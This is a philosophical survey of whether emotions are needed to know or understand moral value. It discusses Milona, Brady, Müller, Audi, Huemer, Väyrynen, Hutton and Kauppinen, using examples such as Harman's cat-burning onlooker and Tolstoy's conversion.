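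Brady first argues that emotions are indiscriminate. Fear follows the principle of "better safe than sorry", so it often comes before there is good evidence of danger, and people need something more discriminating to check it. Milona replies that other kinds of first impressions are also unreliable. A hiker may think she sees a stream in the distance, then realise when she gets closer that it is sunlight on some rocks. Similarly, someone frightened by a rustling bush will usually calm down on learning that it was the wind.

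Brady's second argument is about attention. An emotion draws attention to its object and holds it there, which can lead a person to look for reasons for or against the emotion's accuracy. He says emotions therefore "raise, rather than silence, the justificatory question". Ordinary perception normally settles questions, so he thinks emotion cannot ground moral knowledge in the way that perception grounds empirical knowledge. In Harman's example, the onlooker's anger might make her look more closely and notice that the cat is in agony and that the children are laughing. Her judgement would then rest on these facts, and the anger would only have helped her find them.

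Milona replies that emotions hold people's attention but do not inherently make them reflect. Angry people often just retaliate, and animals have emotions without asking whether those emotions are accurate. Attention affects what people see and can lead them to investigate further, but this does not show that they could learn about the world without perception. This seems right, but Brady can still ask why the onlooker needs her anger once she knows about the agony and the laughter. Milona's best answer is that the onlooker treats these facts as reasons only because of principles she learned through earlier emotions.

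This answer is possible, but the comparison with perception does not support it. Almost everyone agrees that people could not know what colour strawberries are if nobody had ever perceived one, but the two sides dispute whether people could know that cruelty is wrong if nobody had ever felt anything about it. Milona's replies show that Szigeti's and Brady's examples are compatible with sentimental perceptualism. He also claims that the view predicts Szigeti's cases, and that difficult choices like Sophie's may count in its favour. But feelings would presumably be unclear in the same cases if they merely followed people's judgements.

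### Emotions as responses to recognised value

Other philosophers think people recognise value first and then respond to it with emotion. Mitchell (2019) calls this the content-priority view and criticises it in *Pre-Emotional Awareness and the Content-Priority View*. Müller (2021) replies in *In Defence of the Content-Priority View of Emotion*. According to de Sousa (2022), in *Who Needs Values When We Have Valuing?*, Müller thinks the perceptual theory is incoherent because it requires an emotion to apprehend a value and respond to it at the same time.

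Müller distinguishes two senses of "response". Skin burns in response to sunlight whether or not anyone notices the sun. But a chess player who moves her queen in response to her opponent's move has to know about that move, because it is her reason for moving. Müller thinks emotions are responses of the second kind. If a woman fears a dog because of its sharp teeth, her fear makes sense only if she takes the teeth to make the dog dangerous. Someone who keeps the dog to guard her house might find the same teeth reassuring. Müller concludes that the frightened woman must have been aware of the danger before she was afraid.

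Besides what they know about the teeth, the two women may also differ only in that one wants to get past the dog and the other wants to keep burglars out. Müller could say that these desires explain what causes the women's emotions but not what their reasons are. A perceptual theorist might then say that a person takes the teeth as a reason for fear *by* being afraid. Müller would need to show that the person has to take them as a reason before being afraid.

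Mitchell asks what kind of state the earlier awareness of value could be. Like Tappolet, he doubts that it is a judgement, since animals and infants can be afraid without the concept of the fearsome. He also imagines a woman brought up in a grey room who is overcome with awe when she first sees the Grand Canyon, although she has no concept of the awesome. And someone who recoils from a rat that darts across her path hardly has time to judge it disgusting.

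The state that comes before the emotion may be a perception of value. A pilot, for example, can look at a runway with safety in mind without feeling any emotion. But Mitchell objects that people's concerns shape most of what they perceive, so such perception does not pick out anything specific enough for fear or anger to respond to. Kevin Mulligan proposes that the earlier state is a special feeling of value that is not an emotion. Mitchell thinks defenders of this proposal need to show that people can normally tell such a feeling apart from the emotion that follows it.

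Müller denies that he has to say exactly what the earlier state is. Philosophers explain how people use words correctly by attributing to them an implicit grasp of rules they cannot state, even though ordinary accounts of knowledge do not cover this kind of grasp. Müller thinks he can likewise argue that there must be a prior awareness of value, even if no one has yet worked out what kind of state it is. This may be enough to defend the content-priority view, but it leaves open whether recognising value involves affect. The prior awareness need not involve affect if it is a judgement or registers value unconsciously, but if it is a feeling with a positive or negative character, it is affect even though it is not an emotion. Milona thinks his own arguments could be adapted to a view on which emotions respond to such feelings.

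The positions therefore give different accounts of what the onlooker needs in order to know that the burning is wrong:

| Position | What happens when she sees the burning | Could she know it is wrong without affect? |
|---|---|---|
| Sentimental perceptualism | Her anger presents the act as wrong, or her distress presents the suffering as bad and she works out the rest | Only by relying on earlier feelings, her own or someone else's |
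| Szigeti and Brady | Her anger alerts her to the act, and she can assess it without relying on emotion | Yes, though she might be slower to notice it |
| Prior judgement, perception without feeling, or unconscious registration | She registers the wrongness and then gets angry | Yes |
| Prior feeling of value | She feels the act's wrongness and then gets angry | No, but she could know without anger |

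### Judging calmly

People can agree, without feeling angry or picturing a cat, that it is wrong to burn cats for fun. They can also consider whether Robin Hood was right to steal from the rich, or whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. Milona points out that watching a real trolley would not obviously help anyone judge better. If people can learn moral truths by reflection alone, sentimental perceptualists have to explain how feeling could be the source of that knowledge.

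One explanation draws on what Milona says about overruling emotions. Someone who has seen many strawberries believes that they are red and can use that belief with her eyes shut. Similarly, someone who has often felt angry or distressed about cruelty may come to believe that it is wrong and later apply that belief calmly. Her calm judgement would then owe its justification to feelings she had years ago.

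His later explanation, in *Armchair Evaluative Knowledge and Sentimental Perceptualism*, does not require past feelings about similar cases. He suggests that detecting value helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, so natural selection gave humans some innate dispositions to respond to it with affect. Imagined events trigger the same dispositions as real ones, which helps people plan. Anger about an imagined cruelty can therefore be correct, and not by accident, even though no actual wrong causes it. In a note, he adds that contact with real values can change people's dispositions. This might explain why people who have lived through something are sometimes better judges of it than those who have only thought about it.

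These dispositions evolved in the actual world, so Milona expects them to reveal mostly contingent truths. Stamping on people's toes, for example, is normally wrong, but it might not be in a world where it was a painless greeting. He thinks some moral truths are necessary, such as the truth that torturing people just for fun is wrong. He also thinks affect may lead people to discover these truths, but says they would largely be "stumbling upon" them. Many people would expect their knowledge that such torture is wrong to be more secure than that.

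The evolutionary explanation also covers only people who feel something when they imagine a case. Milona says that merely predicting how one would feel is at best a very indirect route to moral knowledge, so for people who feel nothing he has to appeal to principles derived from past feelings. But a person may have learned from her parents that cruelty is wrong, or inferred it from the fact that animals suffer. A sentimental perceptualist will say that her parents relied on their own feelings, or that feeling first taught someone that suffering is bad. This is a coherent account of how her calm judgement could have come from affect, but the judgement itself is not evidence that it did.

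Natural selection also does not explain why these dispositions have to produce feelings. Like Prinz's radar detector, a state could detect something without being felt. Milona treats the felt character of emotions as evidence that they evolved to detect value, but this does not show that only a felt state could detect it.

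## Accounts of recognising moral value without feeling

Sentimental perceptualists trace even calm moral judgements to earlier feelings. Philosophers who think people can recognise value without feeling need an account of their own, and it must not rely on feeling at some unnoticed step. There are three main candidates:

| Account | What the person starts with | What she ends up with | Where feeling is supposed to be absent |
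|---|---|---|---|
| Intuition | A moral claim that she thinks about, such as that it is wrong to break promises | A justified belief in the claim | She can understand the claim, or find that it seems true, while quite calm |
| Moral perception | The sight or sound of an act | An experience in which the act looks or sounds wrong | Training, not emotion, changes how the act looks |
| Trained attention | The sight or sound of an act | Awareness of the features that make it wrong, such as a victim's pain | Practice or instruction directs her attention |

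### Intuition and reasoning

W. D. Ross thought that people can know by reflection that they have some duty to keep promises and not to injure others, even though other duties sometimes outweigh these. Robert Audi defends a version of this view in *The Good in the Right* (2004). He calls a proposition self-evident if anyone who adequately understands it is thereby justified in believing it, and knows it if she believes it on the basis of that understanding. Such a proposition need not be obvious, since someone may have to think for a while about what a promise is before she sees that breaking one counts against an act. She can also understand the principle and still not believe it.

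This definition does not mention feeling, but adequate understanding might still involve it. If fully possessing the concept of wrongness requires having felt something about wrongs, then a person without feeling cannot adequately understand Ross's principles. Audi excludes feeling from what justifies the belief, but he would need a further argument to show that someone without feeling could understand it.

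In *Ethical Intuitionism* (2005), Michael Huemer argues that if a claim seems true to a person, she has some justification for believing it unless she has grounds for doubt. He calls this seeming an intuition when it comes from thinking about the claim itself, rather than from perception, memory or inference. His examples include the intuitions that enjoyment is better than suffering and that it is unjust to punish someone for a crime he did not commit. An intuition is not a belief, because a claim can still seem true to someone after an argument has persuaded her that it is false. Intuitions, like emotions, can therefore conflict with a person's considered moral judgement.

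Huemer's view implies that if a harmless practice seems wrong to a bigot on reflection, he has a little justification for believing that it is wrong until he has a reason to doubt it. Audi avoids this result because a false proposition cannot be self-evident. But a person who misunderstands a principle may be as confident as one who understands it, and the bigot will claim to understand it.

James Hutton, who argues that moral experiences are emotions, notes in *Moral Experience* (2022) that a small group of philosophers, including Kauppinen, hold that moral intuitions are emotions. On their view, the intuition that punishing the innocent is unjust, one of Huemer's examples, is a kind of felt disapproval. Introspection does not refute this view, because people tend to have feelings about the examples that concern what is good. It is hard to find any emotion in Huemer's example that if A is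 better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C, but this claim concerns the logic of comparison rather than what is good.

A person can know a moral principle without yet knowing that a particular act is wrong. On the rationalist picture that Hutton describes, Harman's onlooker perceives only the non-moral features of what the children are doing, then uses reason to apply a principle she already knows. People can judge imagined acts in the same way. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Daniel Wodak counts this in favour of intuitionism, since people can have intuitions about an imaginary runaway trolley but cannot perceive one.

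### Moral properties in perceptual experience

To someone new to forestry, a wood may look like a mass of similar conifers. After she has worked there for a few years, the Scots pines stand out at a glance and the wood looks different. Some philosophers conclude that her visual experience now represents trees as pines, and not just as having certain colours and shapes. This might happen through perceptual learning, in which repeated exposure changes how the visual system itself sorts what reaches the eye, or through cognitive penetration, in which a belief, mood or other mental state directly influences how things look. If her beliefs about pines only led her to look more closely at the bark, their influence would be indirect and would not count as cognitive penetration.

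Hutton (2024), in *Emotion-enriched moral perception*, illustrates cognitive penetration with a recording that sounds like a jumble of whistles. After people hear the ordinary spoken sentence it was made from, they hear the same whistles as words. He thinks most listeners will agree that the whistles themselves sound different, and that they have not just formed a belief about what the recording says.

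If experience can represent trees as pines and whistles as words, perhaps it can also represent acts as wrong. Audi holds a cautious version of this view alongside his intuitionism about principles. *Moral Perception Defended* (Audi 2015) distinguishes seeing an act that is wrong, which a dog can do, from seeing its wrongness. Audi compares seeing wrongness to greeting a friend, which people do by doing something else, such as raising a hand. A passer-by who sees a man slash his neighbour's tyres can thereby see him wrong the neighbour, provided she knows whose car it is and has some idea why that matters. Her sense of wrongness blends with what she sees and responds to it without inference, though Audi does not expect wrongness to have a look as shapes do.

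Audi says that this sense "may (but need not)" be emotional. In one of his examples, an onlooker sees boys and girls with the same infectious disease receive unequal medical supplies, and feels that the distribution does not fit the situation. What she feels counts against the distribution, so it sounds like a negative feeling, even if too slight to call an emotion. Audi could say that it is more like noticing that a step in a proof does not follow. It would then be free of affect, but harder to distinguish from one of Huemer's intuitions.

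Preston Werner makes the bolder claim that we can perceive moral properties. Väyrynen discusses a version of his argument with two onlookers at the burning of the cat. Norma is revolted, and the act immediately strikes her as bad. Alex can tell from the cat's cries that it is in distress but cannot feel anything in response, and he works out that the act is bad by applying norms he has learned. They see the same things and attend to the same places, but their experiences differ. The proposed explanation is that badness is part of what Norma perceives. She responds to badness fairly reliably, would not easily respond this way if nothing bad were happening, and spontaneously forms moral beliefs as a result.

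This argument gives little help to anyone defending recognition without feeling, because the two onlookers differ in that Norma has feelings and Alex does not. Even if badness enters her experience, her emotional dispositions may have put it there. According to Hutton (2023), in *What Attentional Moral Perception Cannot Do but Emotions Can*, Werner accepts that his argument does not rule out the simpler possibility that the difference lies in Norma's feelings and not in what she perceives. Hutton also mentions later work in which Werner appeals to perceptual learning. That appeal better supports recognition without feeling, but only if someone could learn to see cruelty from examples that never moved her.

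Benjamin De Mesel, in *Seeing Color, Seeing Emotion, Seeing Moral Value* (2016), compares seeing moral value to seeing an emotion in someone's face, which may be a better model than seeing colours or trees. Seeing that a person is sad takes concepts and upbringing. An observer can try to see a tear-stained face as happy, whereas nobody can try to see white as black. De Mesel thinks such seeing essentially involves a subjective response. But the response need not be a feeling, since a receptionist can see that a visitor is upset without being upset herself or minding much.

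### Väyrynen's simpler explanation

Väyrynen applies his account of Harman's onlooker to both Norma and Alex. Each moves in thought from the scene to a moral judgement. Norma does this by habit, with accompanying feelings, while Alex does it slowly and deliberately. Väyrynen compares Norma with a physicist like Harman's, who immediately thinks that a proton has gone by. The physicist's response is as reliable and spontaneous as Norma's, but that does not show that the physicist's visual experience represents protons. Väyrynen also compares two wine tasters. Greg says he tastes various qualities in a wine and classifies it as fine on that basis, while Michael says he can taste the fineness. Both can recognise a fine wine, and Väyrynen sees no reason to credit Michael with an ability that Greg lacks. Michael's judgement is just more immediate and more closely connected to his enjoyment.

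Väyrynen's account also covers more cases. Something may strike people as bad when they look at a photograph of a child living on the street, imagine a hit-and-run, or are told about someone screaming abuse at a speaker. One general ability that draws on perception, imagination and belief can explain all these responses, whereas a defender of moral perception needs a second ability to explain responses to acts that the person does not perceive. Moral perception would also be more complicated than seeing pines, since the onlooker's mind would have to add the cat's distress to the colours and sounds, and then add badness to the distress.

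The way people check their moral impressions supports the same conclusion, because it is how they would check an inference. Someone who suspects that an act was not wrong after all usually tries to think of a relevant fact she has overlooked, or imagines the act from another point of view, whereas someone who suspects that a barn is only a painted front walks round to look at the back.

These are mostly arguments from simplicity, and minds may not be simple. Hutton cautions against relying on such arguments too much, quoting the neuroscientist Luiz Pessoa, who holds that emotion and cognition interact throughout the brain. But defenders of moral perception have few other replies to Väyrynen, since according to Hutton nobody has yet found empirical evidence of perceptual experiences with moral content.

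Väyrynen's account is also more useful than moral perception to someone who doubts that feeling is necessary. Alex reaches the same verdict as Norma without her feelings, so feeling seems to affect how quickly the judgement comes and what it is like to make it. But both onlookers rely on moral beliefs they already hold, and habit does not justify those beliefs. Someone who adopts Väyrynen's account still has to explain what justifies them, and may have to appeal to intuition or emotion.

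### Trained attention and Hutton's objections

Vance and Werner (2022), in *Attentional Moral Perception*, offer a more modest theory of moral perception. They hold that people's perceptual attention tends to go to morally relevant features, and that these patterns of attention influence moral judgement. On their account, people need not experience wrongness itself. For example, two passengers on an underground train may have the same view of an uncomfortable woman, but only one notices her discomfort.

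Hutton agrees with Vance and Werner that attention explains three abilities of good moral judges. They notice relevant features that other people miss. They are less often wrong about those features, for instance about whether someone is suffering. And they can pick out the parts of a busy scene that make up a situation worth assessing. Hutton finds the argument that attention improves accuracy rather indirect and supplies a better one from laboratory research. When an arrow on a screen draws people's attention to the place where a target is about to appear, they report the target's visual features more accurately than when the arrow misleads them.

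Attention of this kind does not seem to require affect. A nurse might learn in training to watch a patient's hands and breathing while he insists that he is comfortable, and later do so routinely. If wrongness depends on features such as pain, anyone who reliably attends to those features has much of what she needs to track wrongness.

Hutton first objects that someone can be aware of the relevant features without being aware of wrongness. Some of those features cannot be perceived, such as the history that makes a politician's remark a coded appeal to racists. More seriously, few if any inferences from purely non-moral premises to a moral conclusion are valid. A passenger could notice every sign of the woman's discomfort and still have no grounds for thinking that anyone ought to give up a seat. The passenger needs some other capacity to become aware of moral properties.

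This objection shows that the attentional theory is incomplete, but not that feeling has to complete it. The passenger might attend to the woman's discomfort and then apply a principle known by intuition. Someone who aims only to track wrongness doesn't need to be aware of it, so the objection concerns knowing that something is wrong.

Hutton's second objection concerns moral conversions, in which an experience leads someone to a moral belief that conflicts with her earlier ones. In his main example, from *A Confession*, the young Leo Tolstoy believed in an ethics of progress that allowed capital punishment until he watched an execution in Paris. When he saw the head part from the body and heard it thump into the box, he realised that no theory of progress could justify the execution. Hutton points out that Tolstoy already knew what guillotines do. If a friend had mentioned the thump in an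 argument about progress, it would have been a weak objection. So if the execution had only drawn Tolstoy's attention to such facts, he should have applied his theory to them and gone on approving of capital punishment.

A person can know a fact without giving it its proper weight. Tolstoy might have known that the guillotine kills people without ever dwelling on what is lost when a particular man dies. Hutton accepts that attention can change people's minds by revealing facts they had ignored, so his objection works only if the convert had already taken full account of everything relevant, which is hard to establish about anyone. Tolstoy's account is also hard to rely on, because he was describing his conversion some twenty-five years later and, as Hutton acknowledges, does not state his earlier view of capital punishment quite explicitly.

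### Emotion as the source of new moral beliefs

Hutton proposes instead that good moral judges respond to events with fitting emotions. A good upbringing gives a person emotional dispositions that match how wrongness depends on other features. Tolstoy's horror at what he saw conflicted with his belief in progress, and he gave up the belief. Hutton thinks emotion also explains the patterns of attention that Vance and Werner describe. Anger at a remark fixes a person's attention on the speaker, and the anger may fade when she notices his wry smile and realises that he was teasing.

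In *Emotion-enriched moral perception*, Hutton adds the hypothesis that emotions can penetrate perception. His example comes from George Orwell's essay "A Hanging". Orwell watches a condemned man step aside to avoid a puddle on the way to the gallows, and writes that he then "saw the mystery, the unspeakable wrongness" of cutting the man's life short. On Hutton's hypothesis, Orwell feels a stab of guilt, which makes the hanging look wrong to him. Prior belief could not have had this effect, because Orwell was realising for the first time that hanging was wrong and so had no such belief to influence what he saw.

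Belief would also be a poor source of justification. Hutton imagines Julia, who has concluded by faulty reasoning that homosexuality is wrong. When she sees two men kiss, her belief makes the kiss look wrong to her. This experience cannot make her any more justified than she already was. An experience that gets its moral content from a moral belief can support another moral belief only if the first belief was justified, and that justification still has to be explained.

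Emotions can be unjustified too. Katherine has no principles against homosexuality, but she is outraged when she sees the same two men kiss, and her outrage makes the kiss look wrong to her. Hutton accepts that she is not justified either, because nothing she sees makes the kiss wrong. But he argues that a justified emotion requires only some non-moral information and a response that fits it. Orwell needs to know that he and others are killing a healthy man, and to respond with guilt. He does not need a justified moral belief beforehand, so the regress stops.

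Robert Cowan objects that the guilt then seems to justify the moral belief by itself, which makes the altered perception redundant. Hutton replies that guilt might be justified without being able to justify a belief. If Deonna and Teroni are right, wrongness is not part of the content of guilt, so Orwell might need a perceptual experience that represents the hanging as wrong. Hutton nevertheless calls emotion-enriched perception a hypothesis and grants that his earlier view, on which the emotion is itself the moral experience, is simpler.

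It is less clear why the response that stops the regress has to be an emotion. A person might be brought up to judge acts wrong when they have wrong-making features, without first believing any principle or feeling anything. If this habit matches the moral facts as well as Orwell's guilt does, it seems equally able to stop the regress. Hutton could answer that a judgement needs support, whereas guilt is already an evaluation of the hanging and is not a belief. But Huemer's intuitions are not beliefs either, and they do not have to be felt as good or bad.

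### Whether the objections reach intuition and perception

Hutton's first objection applies to Väyrynen's habitual inferences unless their moral premises have some other support. It does not apply to intuition or moral perception, because an intuition is already about a moral claim, and if people have experiences in which an act looks wrong, those experiences are already an awareness of its wrongness.

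Conversions are more of a challenge. Hutton discusses the case of Fred, a utilitarian who thinks that in rare circumstances slavery could do enough good to be justified. He has read the standard objections and is satisfied that he can answer them. Then he watches *Roots*, a 1977 television series about slavery, and rejects utilitarianism because slavery is obviously wrong. Hutton invents two variations:

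- Barney has Fred's beliefs but lacks the ability to share other people's emotions. He watches the series, understands what the characters are going through and feels nothing, and Hutton expects him to remain a utilitarian.
- Wilma reads the novel instead. She feels the horror and sorrow that Fred felt, and she changes her mind as he did, although she has seen and heard nothing of slavery.

Wilma's case is a problem for theories of moral perception. Their defenders can reply, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests, that they claim only *some* moral beliefs rest on perception. They would then need a second explanation for readers like Wilma. If that explanation also worked for viewers like Fred, there would be no need to appeal to perception in his case. Perceptual learning does not help much with Fred either, because it usually takes many exposures and he changes his mind during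 a television series.

The argument against intuition is weaker. Hutton finds it implausible that *Roots* merely led Fred to notice a principle he had missed. But intuitions can be about particular cases and can conflict with a person's theory. Students sometimes give up utilitarianism after reading a paragraph about a surgeon who kills a healthy patient and uses his organs to save five others. Some may shudder, but others seem to treat the case much as they would a counterexample in mathematics. *Roots* may have given Fred a fuller description of slavery to think about than his books had.

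Hutton can ask why Barney does not have the same intuition. He supports his prediction with Werner's remark that people like Barney have trouble forming moral judgements without rules to apply. Even if that is true, they might have trouble noticing what matters rather than judging it. In another of Hutton's examples, the prediction itself is doubtful. Pius condemns unmarried couples who live together, but stops after he grows fond of two neighbours and learns that they are not married. Benedict finds the same neighbours pleasant enough but forms no bond with them, and Hutton expects him to go on condemning such couples. Yet Benedict might notice that the neighbours treat each other well and harm nobody, and decide that he was mistaken.

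Hutton also considers a possible counterexample to his view. Mr Jaded is a teacher who always knows when a pupil is being rude but cannot state the principles he uses. Rudeness once made him angry, but now he feels nothing and routinely sends the culprits to the headteacher. One of Hutton's replies is that Mr Jaded may have emotions he cannot detect. In experiments, people who see an evocative picture for about 25 milliseconds often report no emotion, even though their bodies react and their later judgements of value change. But if Mr Jaded's state is not felt at all, it is only emotion-like, and he recognises rudeness without affect.

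Hutton's other reply is that Mr Jaded may be inferring that the pupil is being rude, either from principles he cannot put into words or by analogy with rude pupils he remembers. Hutton suggests that these principles and memories originally came from emotion. If Mr Jaded is inferring, he is not having a moral experience in Hutton's sense, which covers only judgements that people do not infer. But he still knows that the pupil is being rude, without feeling anything at the time. Hutton can consistently accept this because he claims that moral *experience* consists of emotion, but allows that people can gain moral knowledge in other ways.

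### Moral testimony

The simplest of these other ways is to be told. Hutton accepts that people who cannot share others' emotions can know by reasoning or testimony that it is wrong to harm animals. Suppose Barney's sister, whose advice he has good reason to trust, tells him that it would be wrong to read their late father's private letters. Barney had no opinion about this, but he believes her and leaves the letters unread. He bases his moral belief on her word and his reasons for trusting it, without having to feel anything. If the belief is true, he seems to know it, just as he would know from her that the letters are in the attic.

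Many philosophers are uneasy about this. Robert Hopkins, in "What Is Wrong with Moral Testimony?" (2007), distinguishes two explanations of their unease. One is that testimony cannot give people moral knowledge. The other is that it can, but people ought not to rely on it and should think moral questions through themselves. Only the first explanation implies that Barney lacks moral knowledge. Alison Hills, for example, accepts that a hearer can gain moral knowledge from testimony, but thinks the hearer may still lack moral understanding.

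The best reason to think that testimony cannot supply moral knowledge is that good moral judges are hard to identify. Anyone can check a weather forecaster's record by looking out of the window, but Barney has no comparable way to check his sister's. He can still find out whether she knows the facts, whether she stands to gain from what she tells him, and whether other sensible people agree with her. Children also get many of their first moral beliefs from adults, usually with much less evidence that the adults are reliable. If Barney does not know that he should leave the letters alone, it is hard to see how a child could know that stealing is wrong when she has only her parents' word for it.

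Barney's sister must have got her belief from somewhere. A sentimental perceptualist will again trace it to someone's feelings, while an intuitionist will say that someone thought about what privacy is and understood that it gives people a reason not to pry. In a community where everyone was like Barney, people could pass the belief on for generations. But nobody there would have had grounds for it in the first place unless the intuitionist is right or people can justify moral beliefs in some other way that does not depend on feeling.

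## What a person without emotions would fail to understand

Barney believed his sister when she told him to leave their father's letters unread, and he may have known she was right without feeling anything. Suppose a woman with no emotions had equally good advice about everything, and so knew as many facts about value as anyone else. Several philosophers think she would still not fully understand what she knew. They describe what she would be missing in different ways, and some of their descriptions would also fit a person who understood value perfectly well but did not know what it is like to be human.

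### Two characters without emotions

In *The Emotions* (2012), Deonna and Teroni imagine a creature who has never had an emotion but has learned to make the same evaluations as other people by watching how they respond. On Blaiklock's reading, the creature can tell that a lion is terrifying even when nobody nearby is terrified. Deonna and Teroni grant that she understands something, "but not, we may think, the point of our evaluative practices". She does not herself care about behaving honourably, so she never experiences a situation as giving her a reason to avoid shame.

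In *Emotion and Evaluative Phenomenology*, Michelle Montague uses the example of Data, the android officer in *Star Trek*, who has no emotions. Her weaker claim is that Data can say that a friend's death is sad, and in some sense know it, but cannot experience its sadness. Her stronger claim is that he does not really know what value and disvalue are. Montague uses Data to separate the absence of emotion from the absence of consciousness. She doubts that a machine with no conscious experience would have any thoughts, so her Data has to be a conscious thinker.

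The weaker claim is hard to deny, because it means little more than that a person without emotions has no emotional experiences. The stronger claim and Deonna and Teroni's claim about the point of evaluating things are more interesting.

Blaiklock doubts that either character makes sense as described. A creature with no emotions at all would presumably lack curiosity, and it is hard to see why she would learn how people use the word "shameful", or do anything else. Data has interests and pursues them, which makes him more like a person who lacks only the stronger emotions. The doubt also shows that the creature lacks both feelings and concerns. If someone could care about behaving honourably without ever feeling anything, she would have her own reasons for judging acts shameful, and Deonna and Teroni's explanation of what the creature fails to understand would not apply to her. They would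 probably reply that nobody can care about anything without being disposed to have emotions about it. That may be true of human beings, but the example does not show that it must be true of everyone.

### Value, or the human response to it

Montague compares Data with someone blind from birth, who can learn from other people that a tomato is red but does not know what red is. *Can Emotions Provide Knowledge, Justification, or Understanding?* (Deonna and Teroni, 2025) describes a view on which the same comparison applies to particular emotions. On this view, a person incapable of anger would use the word "offensive" without understanding what she meant by it.

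What the blind person is missing depends on what red is. If being red is a tendency to look a certain way to people with normal sight, she does not know an essential part of what red is, because she does not know that look. But if being red is reflecting light in a certain way, a blind physicist could know what red is better than most painters do, and would be ignorant only of how red things look to people.

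The comparison with colour therefore supports Montague's stronger claim most easily if value is response-dependent. Yet Montague stresses that the sadness of a friend's death seems to belong to the death itself, independently of anyone's feelings. If it really is independent, someone could say that Data knows all about the badness of the death and is ignorant only of how it affects mourners. Montague would have to show that feeling sad reveals what this independent badness is, and the comparison does not show that.

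Deonna and Teroni also discuss the idea, which Goldie applied to danger, that to think of a remark as offensive is to think of it as making anger appropriate. They point out that both objectivists and subjectivists about value can accept this. If a father beats his toddler, an objectivist will say that anger at him is appropriate because it matches an injustice that exists whatever anyone feels, while a subjectivist will say that it is appropriate because it accords with the angry person's own commitments, for example about physical punishment. On either view, someone who did not know what anger was would lack part of the concept of the offensive.

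But if the injustice exists whatever anyone feels, people might also be able to think about it using a concept unconnected to anger. The creature could then understand the injustice, though not quite as other people do. Analyses of this kind also risk circularity. Deonna and Teroni say in *Which Attitudes for the Fitting Attitude Analysis of Value?* that they must appeal to attitudes a person can have without already possessing the value concept in question. If D'Arms and Jacobson are right, guilt about wrongs does not meet this requirement.

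### Kauppinen's argument

Kauppinen offers an argument that does not depend on value being like colour. He says that people can grasp squareness in experience as well as redness, although whether a thing is square has nothing to do with anyone's experience. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. If a property can be revealed in experience, a person fully grasps it only if she has an experience that reveals what it is to have that property.
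2. Values are by nature positive or negative, and they give people reasons to respond in certain ways.
3. So an experience can reveal what a value is only if the experience is itself positive or negative and directs the person to respond.
4. Only emotions and similar feelings, such as felt attraction and aversion, are like this.
5. So a person fully grasps a value only if she has such a feeling.

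The idea that emotions direct people to respond comes from the Stoics. Epictetus says that even a sage turns pale for a moment when he hears a building collapse, but then refuses to accept that there is anything to fear. Kauppinen likewise thinks that a person may accept or reject what an emotional experience proposes. If a gorilla gets out of its cage, a visitor's fear directs her to protect herself by getting away and to treat the gorilla's strength and apparent intentions as a reason that settles what to do unless there are weighty considerations on the other side. If she goes along with the fear, she will want to run and will believe that the gorilla is dangerous.

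Kauppinen once defended a theory close to the perceptual theory of emotion, but he now rejects it, partly because of Brady's point that an emotion raises the question of whether it is justified, whereas sight normally settles questions. Kauppinen concludes that emotion contributes mainly to understanding value, and he doubts that it justifies beliefs about value. He can therefore accept everything Audi or Huemer says about how people come to know moral truths without feeling, and still hold that such people do not fully understand what they know.

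Kauppinen applies the argument to Jean's theft from the orphan. That night, Jean's guilt directs him to make amends to the boy, and his shame directs him to change his whole way of life. He accepts both directives and searches desperately for the boy to return the coin. Kauppinen says Jean might have done the same things with no more feeling than if he were doing his taxes to avoid trouble with the law. In that case, he would have known that he had done wrong but would not have fully grasped it.

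### Whether the premises are true

The first premise looks plausible for red but less so for squares. Suppose a geometer has never seen or touched a square but can prove every theorem about squares. She doesn't know what squares look like, yet she seems to understand fully what a square is. Kauppinen answers a similar challenge by comparing squares with chiliagons, which have a thousand sides. People can't tell a chiliagon by sight from a figure with a few more sides, and he thinks they therefore grasp chiliagons less well. But anyone who knows that a chiliagon is a plane figure with a thousand straight sides seems to know exactly what it is, even if they can't recognise one by sight. If value is more like a square than like red, a creature without emotions may understand it fully and lack only one way of being aware of it.

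Many philosophers would accept the second premise, though some think that a thoroughly selfish man may have no reason to avoid acting wrongly. The step to the third premise is harder to defend. An experience of a square table need not be square, and it is unclear why an experience of something that directs people to act must itself direct someone to act. Kauppinen could reply that demands differ from squares because a person fully appreciates a demand only when she feels it as a demand on her. But people often understand demands that are not addressed to them. A visitor who hears a sergeant order recruits to stand up knows what he wants and what would count as obeying him, but she feels no pull to stand up herself. Kauppinen might say that she can understand the order only because she has felt the pull of other orders. If so, she needs only to have felt directed at some time, which is less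 than the argument was meant to establish.

The fourth premise depends partly on whether emotions direct people to do things. Kauppinen admits that it takes some work to say what sadness and joy direct people to do. Carruthers, in *On Valence*, argues that the pleasantness or unpleasantness of a feeling represents something as good or bad for the creature having the feeling, and is not a command. The commands he has in mind are about the experience, such as "more of this!", whereas Kauppinen's are about the world. Kauppinen also says he does not need to explain valence in terms of commands. But if Carruthers is right, the unpleasantness of guilt does not by itself support the claim that guilt directs anyone to make amends.

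The premise also includes the claim that only feeling could do this. Kauppinen asks what else could, and expects any apparent example either to involve a feeling or to fall short of full grasp. An editor, for example, might see a misspelt word as something to correct. If she feels slightly irritated, Kauppinen can count that as a felt aversion. If she feels nothing, he can say that she knows the word is wrong but does not fully grasp it. It is hard to see what example could count against him, so the premise has to rest on the claim that revealing a value requires a directive experience, which was already in doubt.

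Jean's story does not settle the matter either. In Kauppinen's telling, Jean first chooses to ignore what he has done, then begins to think about the harm he caused in the light of the bishop's kindness. Perhaps thinking about it properly gave him the understanding, and the guilt followed. *Knowing value and acknowledging value* (2025) contrasts knowing a value with acknowledging it, and denies that making people aware of value is why emotions matter. On a view of this kind, people could know a value without acknowledging it, so Jean may have understood the wrong all along and only acknowledged it during the night.

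Kauppinen's second argument is that people find it hard to grasp a value when they find it hard to feel the matching emotion. In one experiment he cites, by Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov, people were willing to give more to save one child, identified by name and described in detail, than to save a group of eight. Feelings do not grow with the number of victims, and Kauppinen thinks this is why it is so hard to grasp how much worse many deaths are than one. He would expect a similar limit in people who cannot feel guilt.

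The experiment can also support the opposite conclusion. A hospital manager who feels equally little about all nine children, and who sends the money to the eight, seems to understand how the two losses compare better than a donor who weeps over the one. Kauppinen can say that the donor grasps how bad one death is, while the manager only knows that eight are worse. But then fully grasping each value would not be enough to understand how they compare, which is a large part of what people need to understand about value.

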